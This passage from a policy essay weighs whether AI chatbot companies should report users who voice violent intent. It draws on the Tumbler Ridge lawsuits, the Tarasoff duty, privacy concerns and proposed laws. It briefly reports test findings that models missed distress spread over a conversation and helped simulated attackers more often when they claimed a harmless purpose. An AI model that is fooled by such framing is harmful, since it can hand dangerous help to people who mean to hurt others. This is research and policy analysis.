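The list might help with the weakness researchers found when they spread signs of distress over a conversation, but that would need a separate test. The list should also cover what happens after the reply. In December, OpenAI told a US court that ChatGPT had refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI cites these figures in its defence, and they suggest that the model often recognised a problem. But even a hundred refusals should prompt a reviewer to look at the whole conversation, whatever each refusal achieved.

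### Information to withhold from everyone

For some requests, the model doesn't need to judge the user. It should refuse detailed help with making a nerve agent or a more contagious virus, whoever asks. Anyone can claim to be a chemist, the model can't check, and one mistake could kill thousands of people. So even a tiny chance of helping the wrong person can outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else. The few people who need such details for their work can usually get them from colleagues or their laboratory.

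A fixed rule also gives users less reason to lie about their purpose, because the purpose they state doesn't affect the response. In one of the tests with simulated attackers, models helped much more often when the user claimed a harmless purpose.

This argument holds only when the possible harm is very large, the information is hard to find elsewhere, and few people have an ordinary use for it. The waiting time for a gun purchase meets none of these conditions. It is public, hunters need it, and refusing would delay an attacker by about a minute. Whether guards search bags at a county office is a closer case. The possible harm is smaller than with a virus, but visitors can call the office, so withholding the answer from everyone would inconvenience them very little.

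A blanket refusal determines what the model says, but not whether someone should review the conversation. A person who asks about nerve agents after watching a television drama should get the same refusal as one who asks after weeks of writing about revenge, but only the second conversation clearly needs a reviewer.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The legal dispute over reporting goes back to 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient in California, told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided to have him confined and notified the campus police, who released him when he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to an identifiable person must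 take reasonable care to protect that person.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it and four that have recognised no such duty. In California, a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Notifying the police might not have saved Tarasoff, because they already knew about the threat. A chatbot company would find it hard to notify the victim. If a tenant threatens a landlord, for example, the company may not know who the landlord is.

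Lior argues for extending a version of the duty to AI companies, because they too can have special knowledge of a serious danger. She cites a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father says that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. She also thinks the duty would suit AI companies better than therapists, who must break a strict promise of confidentiality to give a warning.

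Weak privacy rules remove an obstacle to reporting, but Nunnelley sees the lack of protection as part of the problem. Nunnelley wants governments to regulate the whole relationship between chatbots and the people who confide in them, possibly including a duty to report.

OpenAI rejects the comparison with therapists in court. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that it has no "special duty to warn", unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Outside court, its founder has drawn on the comparison to argue for confidentiality, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). Ryan Calo, who co-directs the lab, replied that confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending. OpenAI's position in court and its founder's aren't strictly contradictory, because a law could protect users' secrets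 without treating the company as a clinician. But if legislators model that protection on therapists' confidentiality, they have good reason to include the exception for serious threats.

The requirement of an identifiable victim would limit a duty modelled on Tarasoff. Such a duty fits the case of the tenant, who has threatened one man, better than that of the woman, who has named nobody. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote about mass killing without naming a victim, the duty might not have applied to her case either. However, Lior notes that some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable.

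A ruling on the duty may take some time. In September, OpenAI also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

### Accuracy, scale, privacy and silence

Lior concedes that even trained clinicians find violence hard to predict, and that a company's moderators aren't clinicians. Diab adds that chatbots constantly receive violent language from people who are writing crime novels, playing games or venting. A supporter of the duty can reply that the law would require reasonable care, which a company can take and still be wrong. If trained staff had read the whole conversation and written down their reasons, the company would have a defence. But a jury would already know about the attack, so companies would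 expect hindsight to count against them and might report too many people.

Diab fears that police would then have to sort through large numbers of ambiguous reports. Lior addresses this problem in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* by proposing a narrow duty to report, which begins only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. But a company could avoid this duty by employing no reviewers. Lior recognises that companies may avoid learning things that create a duty, and expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

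Under American child protection law, companies must report child exploitation material they know about but don't have to search for it, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI nevertheless sends more than 100,000 such reports in six months, so a duty to report evidently doesn't make every company stop looking. This is limited evidence about violent threats, because known images are much easier to detect than violent plans.

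The privacy objection is also partly about scale. A therapist knows the secrets of a limited number of patients, while a chatbot company holds millions of people's questions about their health, marriages and legal problems. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and give governments access to sensitive material. In an article on Canada's Bill C-34, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms objects to making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, under threat of penalties of up to 3% of global revenue.

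Supporters can answer that a duty limited to flagged conversations need not add any scanning, because companies already scan chats. Lior expects that companies would block their staff from reading unflagged conversations. That would protect most users, but not a novelist whose poisoning scene the software flags.

Diab's last objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think anything they say could bring the police. The model would then lose its main advantage, which is the chance to ask them questions. Most of the people affected would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's 2025 figures implied that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If fear of a report silenced 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people in a week, compared with a little over 200 police referrals in three months. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not report suicidal users, but a frightened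 person may not know that.

OpenAI has said publicly since August 2025 that it may report threats against other people, yet some users still describe violent plans to ChatGPT. But they may not have read the policy, and a new law would get more attention. We don't know how much a legal duty to report would discourage such disclosures, so the risk is a reason to keep the duty narrow and explain it clearly, rather than a decisive argument against it.

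### An independent triage body

Bélisle-Pipon proposes that companies send very worrying cases to an independent digital safety commission, where trained threat assessors would decide what to do. Van Dort suggests a similar system for the United States, modelled on the clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Companies would have to report serious threats to a tipline, and experts would decide whether to involve the police.

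The best argument for a triage body like the one Van Dort proposes is that it offers an option between banning a user and sending the police. A check by a nurse or an experienced assessor does much less harm to an innocent user than a police visit, so it is justified at a lower probability of violence. But Van Dort would only require companies to report credible threats of serious, imminent harm. Companies would then face the same judgment that OpenAI faced in June 2025, and she accepts that her proposal might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge. The triage body would be more useful with a lower reporting threshold, as long as companies reported any imminent danger directly to the police.

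Diab objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations to find the cases, and that the agency would still be working from fragments of language, without the facts of the person's life. The first objection is correct, but whether the second holds depends on the agency's powers. FTAC also starts with strange messages from people it has never met, but its staff can consult police and medical records. An agency with the same access would add evidence from outside the chat, while one that only reread the transcript would probably repeat the company's mistakes.

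Those powers would make the intrusion more serious, because an angry remark to a chatbot could lead an official to open someone's medical file. FTAC's limits on what its nurses may tell police colleagues would be a sensible minimum safeguard.

The workload for a national agency may be manageable. On the imaginary platform with a billion users, about 10,000 people remained after the reviewers' stage. A country with 2% of the users would receive about 200 cases, whereas FTAC handles about 1,000 referrals a year. But if the reviewers shared the software's errors and cleared only 90% of harmless users, the country would receive about 2,000 cases and need an agency with twice FTAC's capacity just for one company's referrals.

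### Voluntary standards and the law

Diab would prefer governments to negotiate voluntary standards with each company, with help from police and health professionals. He argues that a strict duty would make technology companies predict violent crime, which they are poorly equipped to do. Bélisle-Pipon replies that Canada's existing voluntary code has no legal force and no penalties, so OpenAI was bound only by its own policy when it flagged the attacker's account.

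OpenAI's recent conduct partly supports each of them. The company made its referral criteria more flexible without a law requiring it, which shows that voluntary change can be quick. But its public promises to Canada came only after eight people had been killed, and those promises don't bind its competitors.

Existing law mostly permits reporting without requiring it. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally stops companies from giving customers' communications to the government, except when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. She found no American law that requires them to report such a threat. Canada's privacy law has a similar exception, which Bélisle-Pipon says legislators wrote for clear-cut crises rather than ambiguous chats. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires large online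 platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety, though how far this applies to private conversations with a chatbot is a separate question.

American states have begun to regulate chatbots, but much of the new law concerns suicide and children. California's SB 243 requires protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm (California State Assembly, 2026). Oregon's law on companion chatbots takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and allows people to sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

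The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available. Because the rule depends on what users say they intend, it would cover the tenant's threat but not the woman's questions or anything the garden centre employee wrote about his manager. In threat assessment terms, it would cover people who make threats but miss those who pose a threat without stating it.

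Another part of the bill could cover both. A new Digital Safety Commission would have to write guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would apply to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person. That wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so it could include the kind of case OpenAI decided not to refer in 2025. However, the bill calls for guidelines rather than a duty to report, and it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content.

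The bill would also require companies to tell the commission their criteria for police referrals, how many they make, and to which agencies. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each referral. Outsiders would still learn more than OpenAI now publishes, but the listed requirements don't include what the police found.

None of this will happen soon. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee planned to begin hearings in the week of 16 November and that the commission doesn't yet exist. An opposition member told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and producing rules or guidance would probably take 12 to 18 months or more. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable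 searches among the rights the bill may affect, so a court challenge is also possible.

### Who should decide

The model has to decide how to reply because nobody else is there when the message arrives. It can safely have considerable freedom to take mild measures, such as asking a question, offering help or withholding a detail. If it misjudges the garden centre employee, he may be annoyed, but he can explain himself in the next message.

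A report to the police is different because the user can't easily undo it and may not know about it until officers arrive. Models can be biased by a user's apparent race or age, and they may all repeat the same error. They also can't check the facts. Trained staff should therefore make this decision, and they should read the conversation themselves before relying on the model's summary. The best argument for letting the model call the police is speed, since an attack could begin while the case waits in a queue. A company can deal with that without giving the model the decision by paying staff to review the most urgent flags day and night.

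Human review can be too slow for milder decisions. The California State Assembly describes a bill that would require a companion chatbot to encourage users to seek human support after a first credible statement that they intend to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a moderator had reviewed the case. This puts a person in charge, but may leave a desperate user with no reply when they most need one. If ChatGPT applied this rule to everyone, and a tenth of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning made a second statement within 72 hours, 120,000 conversations a week would stop. Reviewing them would take 240 full-time reviewers, each handling 100 a day. It would be better to flag the conversation and let the chatbot keep offering help, without discussing anything the user could use to hurt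 someone.

Requiring a human decision also does not settle who should make it. Bélisle-Pipon says that software engineers and content moderators were making assessments that call for forensic psychologists. OpenAI has since said that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. If that is true, better training for the reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

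Senior managers may know more than a reviewer about the law and past mistakes. They also have to think about the company's reputation, which has no bearing on whether a user is dangerous. A company could let its trained assessors make the referral decision and require any manager who overrules them to give written reasons. When the assessors disagree, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025, they could ask an outside threat assessor for a second opinion before closing the case.
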